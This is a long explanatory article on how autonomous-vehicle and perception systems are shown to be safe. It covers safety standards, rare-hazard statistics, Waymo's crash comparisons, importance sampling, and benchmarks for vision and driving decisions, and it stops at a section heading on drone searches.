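ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard for dangers that arise in road vehicles without any part breaking. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. The developer's task differs for each group:

| | Known scenario | Unknown scenario |
|---|---|---|
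| **Safe** | Confirm that it stays safe after each change | No action possible or needed |
| **Unsafe** | Change the system or restrict where it operates | Search for it, so that it becomes known |

A developer can test a fix for a known unsafe scenario directly. For unknown scenarios, the standard relies on exploration, such as long drives and randomized simulation, and on an argument that the remaining risk is below a target the developer has set and justified. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticizes the terminology of industry standards for emphasizing specifically identified hazards and carrying over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles.

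UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that grew out of a draft by Koopman and first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It deals with unknown dangers partly through indicators that the company tracks during operation. For example, if the safety case assumes that cars enter closed lanes less than once in a million miles, the company counts the entries to check that assumption and may discover an error before anyone is hurt. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

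Governments have begun to write similar requirements into regulation. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under one of the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, manufacturers must provide a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

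Neither text binds American robotaxi companies yet. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of the global regulation into its own rules, but can give notice that it will not. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on July 30. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was still pending in early December. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a guidance document on applying both texts went to the forum's November session. The European Union already requires manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout the system's lifetime.

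The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation does not set a single performance figure. A co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said they rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits unknown dangers, which no fixed test can include. But it leaves regulators to judge whether a company has driven enough miles to support its safety case, and the answer depends on how many kinds of rare danger there are.

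### How a heavy tail limits learning from experience

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of danger and a car meets each kind once per 10 million miles on average. An untested system meets one of them about every 1,000 miles. The developer drives 50 million miles and fixes each kind after first meeting it. Each kind comes up five times on average, so the chance of never meeting a given kind is e⁻⁵, or 0.67%. About 67 kinds remain unseen, and together they cause about one surprise per 148,000 miles, which is 148 times rarer than before testing.

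Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per billion miles. This system starts out better, with a surprise every 10,000 miles. But in the same 50 million miles, the developer expects only 0.05 encounters with any given kind, so the chance of missing it is e^(−0.05), or 95%. About 95,100 kinds remain, and they cause a surprise about every 10,500 miles, an improvement of about 5%.

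In general, if danger i occurs at a rate of λᵢ per mile, the rate of surprises after m miles is:

Σ λᵢ × e^(−λᵢ × m)

For a given m, a kind of danger contributes most to this sum if it occurs about once in m miles. The developer has probably met the more frequent kinds, and each of the rarer kinds adds little by itself. After 50 million miles of testing, the dangers the developer has not met are therefore mainly those that occur about once in 50 million miles or less often, and the remaining risk depends on how many of those exist.

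Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used this pattern to argue that a developer cannot count on reaching safety by fixing surprises one at a time. He compared two cases in which a car starts with one surprise per million miles and the developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developer sees only 1% of them, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The developer cannot tell the two cases apart from the starting rate, which is the same in both.

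The developer's own log can give a better indication of how often new kinds of incident will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. In the example with 10,000 kinds, about 337 kinds would appear in the log only once. Dividing 337 by 50 million miles gives one new kind per 148,000 miles, the same as the direct calculation. In the example with 100,000 kinds, about 4,760 of the 4,880 kinds in the log would appear only once, which correctly implies one new kind every 10,500 miles. The estimate works only if engineers keep logging encounters after a fix and group incidents sensibly. If they file every kind of road closure under one heading, the system will look safer than it is.

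These calculations assume that events are independent, that their rates stay constant, and that every fix works. Koopman, Kane and Black give several reasons to doubt independence across a fleet. A flood or blizzard affects many cars in the same area at once, and on Halloween many people wear unfamiliar costumes on the same night. Fifty million miles in a dry year therefore provide less information about storms than the formula assumes. When a storm comes, many cars can meet the same unfamiliar danger before anyone has time to correct the first failure.

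The recalls for closed lanes and school buses cast doubt on the assumption that every fix works. If each attempted fix has an 80% chance of working and engineers try again after every further encounter, about 183 dangers remain in the example with 10,000 kinds, instead of 67. The car then meets one every 55,000 miles instead of every 148,000. A fix can also create a new danger, which would make the result worse.

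Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that a company aggressively monitor unusual situations and near misses, and respond before a similar case causes a loss. But the company must then show that it can respond faster than the danger recurs, which is difficult when a storm causes the danger.

### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

A safety case also needs evidence about the overall rate of harm. If fatal accidents occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). A developer with a clean record who wants to claim 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ must have driven far enough that a car with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of doing as well. Setting e^(−λm) to 0.05 gives:

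m = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

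A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. For reported injuries, which are much more common than deaths, the 11 billion falls to 161 million.

The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings do not change. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* states this assumption and agrees that it takes a long time to support an acceptable claim with mileage alone. Software updates break the assumption because miles driven before an update are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault.

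A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also finds it unrealistic to start from complete ignorance, since nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence before it drives. Suppose engineering evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities: the car's fatality rate is either half the human rate or four times the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises to about 98%. That is much faster than the zero-failure bound would suggest, but it depends on ruling out every rate in between.

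The same bound applies to detectors used in rescue. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 10% of people at dusk, a team needs about 30 independent trials at dusk without a miss. Thirty frames of the same person do not count as 30 independent trials, because whatever hides the person in one frame probably hides them in the next.

### What Waymo's crash record settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human figures to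 match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% not reported to the police.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily produce three crashes when the expected number was one or eight. If the human rate is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the lower end. Crashes that injured pedestrians were also much rarer, with seven against an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes that caused injuries, with 88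 against an expected 169.

Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries, since a robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside who could be injured. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the rate of airbag deployments fell by about as much. Waymo also doesn't adjust its airbag and serious-injury comparisons for unreported crashes by human drivers, which probably makes those drivers look safer than they are.

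The comparison does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish deaths separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes that no deaths have occurred, and the national rate they use includes freeways. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues in *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that Waymo needs about a billion more miles of data to support its safety claims. That figure is reasonable for deaths, since by Kalra and Paddock's formula it would take roughly 1.1 billion miles to show that the cars had half the human fatality rate. It is much too pessimistic for injuries, because the difference is already far larger than chance could explain.

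Critics also question the comparison itself. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warns against comparing low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo partly addresses this objection by adjusting for location. But the company lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day, and the cities in its comparison get little snow.

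The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's result shows that its cars crash less than current traffic, an easier test than matching the "competent and careful" driver in the UN regulation. The age of human drivers' cars matters less. A study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all cars and 90% fewer than for recent models. Police-reported crashes give a similar result, which is relevant because Koopman objects to relying only on paid insurance claims.

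### How a good average can coexist with unsolved failures

Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls barely affect its crash rates. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. Suppose that one such pass in 2,000 injures a child. Twenty passes would then have about a 1% chance of causing an injury, so the crash record would almost certainly look the same whether or not Waymo had fixed the fault. The crash-rate comparison also excludes the entries into closed freeway lanes, because it covers only surface streets.

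Even a danger that hurts people can be hard to see in an average crash rate. If a new fault caused one serious injury per 100 million miles, it would roughly double Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, from 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles. The new rate would still be about 90% below the human rate. Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions, so a fault in the latest release has little effect on the combined rate at first.

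Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a company must address "risk hot-spots", which are particular people, places or situations with high risk. Koopman and Widen propose several requirements beyond being safer on average than human drivers. For example, a company should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, and its software should not drive in ways that would be negligent for a person.

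The argument for giving average safety more weight is strong. Waymo cites modelling by the research organization RAND in which deploying cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If Waymo's injury figures are right, withdrawing its cars from city streets because of the school-bus failures would probably increase injuries overall. But regulators rarely have to choose between accepting every failure and ending the service. California barred Waymo from freeways while leaving it on city streets, where the evidence for its cars is strongest. Average safety is useful for deciding whether a service should operate at all, but the record for a particular danger is a better guide to where it may operate and what the company must fix.

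### Needing fewer miles through importance sampling

Simulation can supply evidence on rare dangers much faster than driving, but a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful trips. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each simulated crash in situation x counts not as one crash but as:

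w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulated trips. On average it equals the true rate, because the weight cancels the extra frequency.

Suppose that on one real trip in 100,000 another driver cuts in and brakes hard. A tester makes this happen on half of 10,000 simulated trips and leaves the rest in their natural proportions. The car crashes on 100 of the 5,000 trips with a cut-in and on none of the others. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 10,000, or one crash per 5 million trips. Without importance sampling, the tester would have to simulate about 500 million trips to observe 100 such crashes.

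The method can fail badly if the tester emphasizes the wrong dangers. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a tree has fallen across the road, which happens on one trip in a million. The true rate is then 1.2 crashes per million trips, six times the estimate. Fallen trees are half as common in the simulation as on real roads, so 10,000 simulated trips have a 99.5% chance of including none. The tester would then see 100 consistent crashes and a narrow margin of error, with no sign that the main danger was missing. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single fallen tree would push the estimate to more than 160 times the true rate.

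Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, proposed combining accelerated evaluation for the situations behind the most common crashes with tests of ordinary driving competence and of corner cases. Liu and Feng (2022) describe rare, safety-critical situations as a critical bottleneck in reaching human-level safety, even after millions of miles on public roads. Statistical estimation gets harder as simulated trips get longer, because each altered action by another vehicle has its own weight and the weights multiply. Altering many actions can leave a few trips with very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable.

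In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles in a simulation to behave naturally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre only when it could plausibly cause a crash. To make the training feasible, they removed uneventful moments from the training data, so the program learned only from critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

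A faster test does not help if the probabilities p(x) are wrong. If the tester assumes that drivers cut in on one trip in 100,000 but they do so on one in 20,000, the real crash rate in the earlier example is five times the estimate, however many trips the tester simulates. To improve these probabilities, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits a single power law to data on human and automated driving from several continents, including rare, dangerous behaviour. Under a power law, probability falls much more slowly as actions become more extreme than it does under a bell curve. Simulations based on this model produced crash rates per million miles consistent with real statistics, which supports the overall distribution but does not establish the probability of each particular danger.

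Importance sampling also cannot reveal a danger that the simulator does not contain. If nobody has modelled a hand-held stop sign, it never appears, and no weight can correct for its absence. Koopman's 2018 slides make the same criticism of closed test courses, where the car faces only situations that someone thought to set up. Reusing the same simulations makes the problem worse, which Koopman and colleagues call the "pesticide paradox". A system that engineers have corrected until it passes a set of simulations is free only of the faults those simulations can find. Finding the other faults still requires driving on real roads, so a developer who relies on simulation for known dangers also needs to track how often the cars meet something new.

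## Testing road vision on rare objects and bad conditions

To rank dangers, a team needs to know how often its system mishandles each one. The vision model therefore needs a separate score for each condition and each kind of object, because a single score for the whole test set can hide a complete failure on one of them.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 objects in a test set are people in wheelchairs. The old version of a detector found 60 of them, and the new version finds none. Overall recall falls by only 0.06 percentage points, for example from 90% to 89.94%. A fresh sample of 100,000 objects from the same streets would typically shift the result by about 0.1 points by chance, so nobody looking only at overall recall would notice the change.

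Many benchmarks score each class and then average the scores. With 90 classes, a 60-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.67 points, which small gains in other classes can cancel out. It is safer to check the score for each class and condition separately, along with the number of examples. If a detector finds 30 of 50 wheelchair users, its measured recall is 60%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

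Before the test, the team should also fix the confidence threshold at the value the car will use. If it chooses the best threshold for each driving condition afterwards, its results apply to a car that can always identify the condition it is driving in.

### Adding fog, blur and noise to ordinary images

The easiest test to run starts from labeled images taken in good conditions. Software adds an effect such as fog, blur or noise at a chosen strength, and the team runs the model on the altered images. The objects have not moved, so the original labels still apply and any drop in the score comes from the effect.

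In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied 15 standard effects to Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score for a class is usually intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class divided by the number that the model, the labels or both assign to it. The mIoU is the mean over all classes.

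The effects come in five levels of strength, and Agnihotri and colleagues used the third because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. They report each model's worst result as well as its mean, because a model that scores 70% under 14 effects and only 20% in fog still has a mean of 67%. The worst result suits a safety test better.

Synthetic effects change how a scene looks but not what is in it. Adding snow to an image of a summer street leaves the pedestrians in summer clothes and on the sidewalk, even where real snow would block the sidewalk and push them into the road. The standard fog effect also does not vary with distance, whereas real fog hides a pedestrian 80 metres away much more than one at 10 metres.

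### Real footage in bad weather and darkness

Real footage avoids these problems but costs more to film and label. The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), a widely used collection, shows streets in fog, rain and snow, and at night. It includes images of the same places in clear conditions, so a tester can separate the effect of the weather from that of the street. Testers use the same scoring measure as for synthetic images.

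*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,012 images in ACDC. It also labels fog, snow and tunnels in images from 11 driving datasets, which gives testers a larger pool of real scenes. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns sun glare, fog and airborne dust, but ACDC covers only fog. Any such collection is also likely to lack the worst weather, because someone has to drive through the conditions to film them.

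Agnihotri and colleagues tested the common objection that synthetic effects do not predict real failures. For models trained on Cityscapes, they compared scores under synthetic effects with scores on ACDC. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation across models |
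|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The objection is largely right about fog and night but not about snow. The standard brightness effect makes an image lighter, so the poor result for night is unsurprising. The frost effect, which overlays a photograph of ice crystals on the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

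*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison but goes too far in concluding that engineers do not need to film bad conditions in the wild. A correlation of 0.270 means that the synthetic test accounts for only about 7% of the variation between models at night. Even a high correlation shows only that the two tests rank models similarly, so the best model under synthetic snow may still be unsafe in real snow. Some of the correlation may also arise because stronger models do better on almost any images. Synthetic effects are useful for quickly comparing many versions during development, but a safety case needs real footage of each condition in which the car will drive.

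### Rare objects and the difficulty of finding them

CODA tests whether detectors find unusual objects, including objects for which they have no category. Its creators selected the images from three existing driving datasets. Embacher and colleagues count 1,500 images and 34 classes in the first version, and 9,768 images and 43 classes in the 2022 version.

Selecting images in advance makes the test practical but distorts it. Rare objects appear far more often in CODA than on real roads, so a detector's precision will be higher on CODA than in traffic. The selection method can also miss the objects that are hardest to recognize, which matter most in a safety test.

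Embacher and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, avoided selection by having people inspect every image in 11 source datasets. This took eight months and averaged more than a minute per image. The resulting dataset, SearchAD, has 423,798 images and more than 513,000 labeled boxes in 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, firefighters, loose balls and people on crutches. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Only one of the source datasets contains all 90 classes.

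The SearchAD benchmark tests programs that search a large collection for images matching a description, such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches"; it does not test a car's detector. A developer with millions of unlabeled images needs such a program to assemble a test set for a rare class. The main score, mean average precision, is 100% if a program ranks every relevant image ahead of every irrelevant one for all 90 classes. The best program that had not trained on SearchAD scored 14.27%. Training on SearchAD raised another program's score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

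Many of the wrong results were related to the search term. Searches for cows returned road signs picturing a cow, and searches for cars with an open hood returned cars with an open trunk. Object size mattered even more, with one program scoring 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. A team that builds its test set with such a search will therefore mostly collect large, clearly visible examples, and will probably overestimate how well its detector finds small and distant ones.

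### Using image generators to search for failures

A team that has no footage of a situation can generate some. *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) presents AUTHENTICATION, a method that looks for surroundings in which a detector fails on a familiar object. It starts from a photograph of a white car, a truck or a drone. A segmentation model outlines the object, and an image generator repaints everything else to match a text prompt describing, for example, an autumn road in fog. The object's pixels stay the same, so a new detection error must come from the surroundings.

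The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Zarei and colleagues adjust the noise ε along the way to make the detector's loss L larger:

new ε = ε + α × ∂L/∂ε

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. Unlike training, this search leaves the detector alone and changes only the image.

In 6.58% of the generated images, the detector missed the object, put it in the wrong category or reported an object that was not there. The researchers examined 81 failures involving the car in detail. Misses often occurred in low-contrast scenes with fog or rain, while trees and signs were common causes of false detections. The detector repeatedly mistook the car for a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. Changing the car's colour or the season in an image often did not remove the failure, so engineers can use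 such edits to test their explanations.

The method deliberately searches for failures, so the 6.58% does not estimate how often the detector would fail on the road. The importance-sampling correction cannot fix this, because nobody knows how probable each generated scene is in real traffic. Some generated images contained unnatural objects or uneven road markings. The researchers found that images that caused failures were at least as similar to the original photograph as the other generated images were, but this does not show that either group is realistic.

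They also had a language model, GPT-4o, write explanations of the failures from maps of the regions that influenced the detector. Its explanations described the images accurately but tended to report errors the detector had not made. When the detector had not failed on a car image, the explanation correctly mentioned no error only about 17% of the time. An engineer should treat both the image and its explanation as suggestions for what to film next. If the detector also fails on real photographs of autumn roads in fog, the team has found a genuine weakness.

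### Weighting a miss by its relevance to the drive

All of these tests will turn up misses that make no difference to the car, such as a pedestrian on a distant sidewalk. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, propose giving each wrong pixel i a weight w(i) when calculating the IoU:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + Σ w(i) over the wrong pixels)

Suppose a model labels 80 pixels of a person correctly and gets 20 wrong. The ordinary IoU is 80/100, or 80%. If the person is directly ahead and each error has a weight of 2, the result is 80/120, or 67%. If the person is far away and the weight is 0.5, the result is 80/90, or 89%.

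Breitenstein and colleagues set the weight from five criteria. Errors count more where the scene is crowded, where the model's confidence is low, where the predicted class is unusual for that part of the image, and where the car could arrive soon. The fifth criterion is how harmful the confusion is, which they rate by the severity of the injuries it could cause. They rate labeling a person as road as the most harmful, because the car might drive there. To estimate how soon the car could arrive, they assume a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres.

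In one demonstration, part of a nearby person was relabeled as road in the model's output for a single image. The image's ordinary mIoU was 60.67%, close to the single-image average of 61.47%, so it did not stand out. Its weighted score was 56.03%. On a small set of difficult images, weighting lowered the score from 74.12% to 72.33%, and the largest drop, from 54.06% to 48.98%, was for changes such as weather. The set had only three images for each type of difficulty, too few to establish which types matter most.

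The confidence criterion penalizes a model more for being unsure about a pedestrian than for confidently labeling the pedestrian as road. This may be reasonable for finding images worth studying, as Breitenstein and colleagues intend, but it is the wrong way round for judging safety, because a confident error gives the rest of the system no reason to slow down. A team that adopts the method for safety tests should leave this criterion out and base the weights on position, speed and the consequences of the error. For a pedestrian detector, the team could simply count missed people for whom the car would have to brake or steer.

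### Scoring driving decisions in unusual scenes

Weights are still only a guess at what the car would do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, point out that errors in a component do not necessarily affect the whole system. If a detector loses a cyclist for one frame and finds them in the next, the planner may never react. The system can also fail when perception works, as when Waymo's car detected floodwater and drove on. Li and colleagues therefore test perception separately and then measure the whole system by results such as collisions and completed routes.

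Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tests decisions in rare scenes. Automatic rules and a language model searched one set of driving logs covering 6.4 million miles for these scenes and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories covering situations such as construction zones, emergency vehicles, animals and flooded roads.

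The model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It outputs a path for the next five seconds. For each scene, human raters chose the moment when the danger becomes visible and graded three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a violation involving safety, the law or slow reactions, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

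A model's path receives the grade of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. For a car moving at 11 metres per second (25 mph) or faster, this means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. The limits shrink to half that at walking pace. Beyond the limits, the grade falls quickly:

score = grade × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the deviation divided by the limit, taken in the direction where that ratio is larger. At each time, the model gets its highest score against any of the three rated paths. The final score is the average of the two results, with a minimum of 4. If the model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 after three seconds, it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. If it is back within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10, and the average is 8.15.

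This method allows for several good solutions in a scene, but a path one metre closer to a cyclist than the best path can still get full marks. Because no plan can score below 4, the average also doesn't show how bad the worst plans are. A model that scores 8.35 in 19 scenes and drives into a pedestrian in the twentieth averages about 8.13.

That is close to the best published result, the 8.135 that *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports on Waymo's hidden test set. A vision-language-action model (VLA) reasons in words about camera images before planning a path, and the paper's system adjusts how strongly the model relies on that reasoning. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026). In 2025, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.986. *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86, the highest score among the methods it lists that do not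 use reinforcement learning (training by reward).

The gain since 2025 is only 0.15 points, and the overall score is an average over the 11 categories. A model could therefore gain 0.15 points overall by improving by 1.6 points in one category and not at all in the others, or could lose as much in construction zones and make it up elsewhere. *DriveMA* also lists results for one hard category, "Spotlight", which Waymo assembled by searching its logs for unusual objects:

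| Model | All scenes | Spotlight | Average distance from the recorded path over 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 | 2.81 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 | 2.89 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.57 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 7.204 | 2.65 m |
| DriveMA-2B | 8.060 | 7.251 | Below 2.65 m |

DiffusionLTF beats Swin-Trajectory overall but does worse on Spotlight. FROST-Drive strays furthest from the recorded path, yet raters gave it the third-best score. Xu and colleagues also found only a mild relationship between distance from the recorded path and rater score across 19 submissions. They report that reinforcement learning helped more when the reward was the rater score. But a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving once developers train for that score.

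Waymo's *Challenges* page states that the company is not running a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit models. Waymo allows six submissions every 30 days, which limits how far a team can tune a model to the hidden test.

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) tests the prediction component rather than vision, since the input is a map and the recorded positions of other road users. The team ranked about 170,000 recorded scenes by danger. Because crashes are very rare in such data, they also calculated what would have happened if a driver had carried on at the same speed. A scene in which someone braked early and avoided a crash therefore counts as dangerous. They trained models on the 80% of scenes with the lowest danger scores and tested them on the other 20%.

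For the more accurate of their two models, the average number of collisions between a predicted path and other road users' recorded paths rose from 0.044 to 0.100. Its average distance error barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.74 metres. When the researchers split the scenes at random instead, the collision rate did not rise. Part of the increase came from the scenes, because the recorded paths also produced more apparent collisions, up from 0.005 to 0.017. But the gap between the model's rate and the recorded paths' rate still roughly doubled. Changes to the training lowered the model's collision rate by 14% but raised its distance error to 0.89 metres, so a team that looked only at distance would have rejected the improvement.

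### When the car's actions change the scene

The tests on Waymo's dataset and SafeShift are open-loop, meaning that they use recordings and the model's output doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan in a simulator or on a track, so the next images depend on where it has gone. A small steering error can then grow as the car drifts into positions that weren't in its training data.

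Tests on recordings use real images, but they can reward the wrong skill. Xu and colleagues mention studies of an older dataset, nuScenes, in which models scored well by extending the car's past movement without using the cameras. Scoring a plan at a single moment also misses errors that develop later. In one of Waymo's school-bus incidents, for example, the car slowed down before it passed the bus, so a five-second plan made when the bus first came into view might have received a full score.

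Developers now often combine several kinds of test. *GGDriver* (2026), a planning model that uses four cameras, reports results on Waymo's dataset, NAVSIM versions 1 and 2, and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM version 1 checks whether a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road, is comfortable and makes progress, but the other road users keep to their recorded movements. Version 2 adds a second stage in which the surroundings react. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop, with the model driving 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

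Closed-loop testing is also limited, because simulated images differ from real ones. A model may fail in CARLA because of the graphics, or succeed there and still fail on a real wet road with reflections that the simulator does not reproduce. Xu and colleagues chose recordings for Waymo's dataset because simulating realistic sensor data would have required too much computing power. A team can use recordings to check whether its model recognizes real dangers and closed-loop tests to check what the car does over the following minute, but it should not expect either method to do both.

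### A test report for an imaginary pedestrian detector

Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 people at the threshold the car will use. The team counts each person once, however many frames they appear in. A "critical miss" is a failure to detect someone the car would have had to brake or steer to avoid. All the figures are invented, and the groups do not overlap.

| Group | People | Found | Recall | Plausible range (95%) | Critical misses |
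|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 7,760 | 97% | 96.6–97.4% | 6 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 930 | 93% | 91–94% | 7 |
| Night | 900 | 792 | 88% | 86–90% | 27 |
| Fog | 60 | 42 | 70% | 57–80% | 9 |
| Wheelchair users, clear day | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% | 8 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **9,544** | **95.4%** | **95.0–95.8%** | **57** |

The overall recall of 95.4% is a poor guide to recall for people in fog and wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the test set but 30% of the critical misses. Almost half of the critical misses occur at night, and the night sample is large enough to show clearly that recall is lower than by day.

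The fog result is less precise, but even the top of its range is far below the result for clear days. The team had also measured a recall of 91% on clear-day images with synthetic fog added, but it should rely on the 60 real cases because synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog. Until the team has more footage, it has good reason to keep the car from driving in fog.

To learn how to correct the misses in each group, the team lowers the detector's threshold and repeats the test. In fog, the detector finds 10 of the 18 people it had missed, but raises many more false alarms. Its response to those 10 people had been too weak to pass the original threshold, so a lower threshold in fog, or a second sensor to confirm weak detections, could help. With the lower threshold, the detector finds only 2 of the 20 wheelchair users it had missed. It hardly responds to the other 18, so the team probably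 needs more training images of wheelchair users.

The breakdown also matters when the team compares versions. Suppose the next version finds 80 more people on clear days and eight fewer wheelchair users. Overall recall rises to 96.2%, while recall for wheelchair users falls from 50% to 30%. A team that had set a minimum for each group before the test would not release this version.

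## Testing rescue systems in the conditions of real emergencies

Rescue teams have far less real footage for testing a detector than robotaxi companies do. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, while *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) identifies only three searches that had used automated detection. One succeeded, in Poland in 2021, when the missing hiker was on open ground and still able to walk. Researchers therefore test mostly on staged photographs, few of which resemble an emergency.

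### How a drone search works

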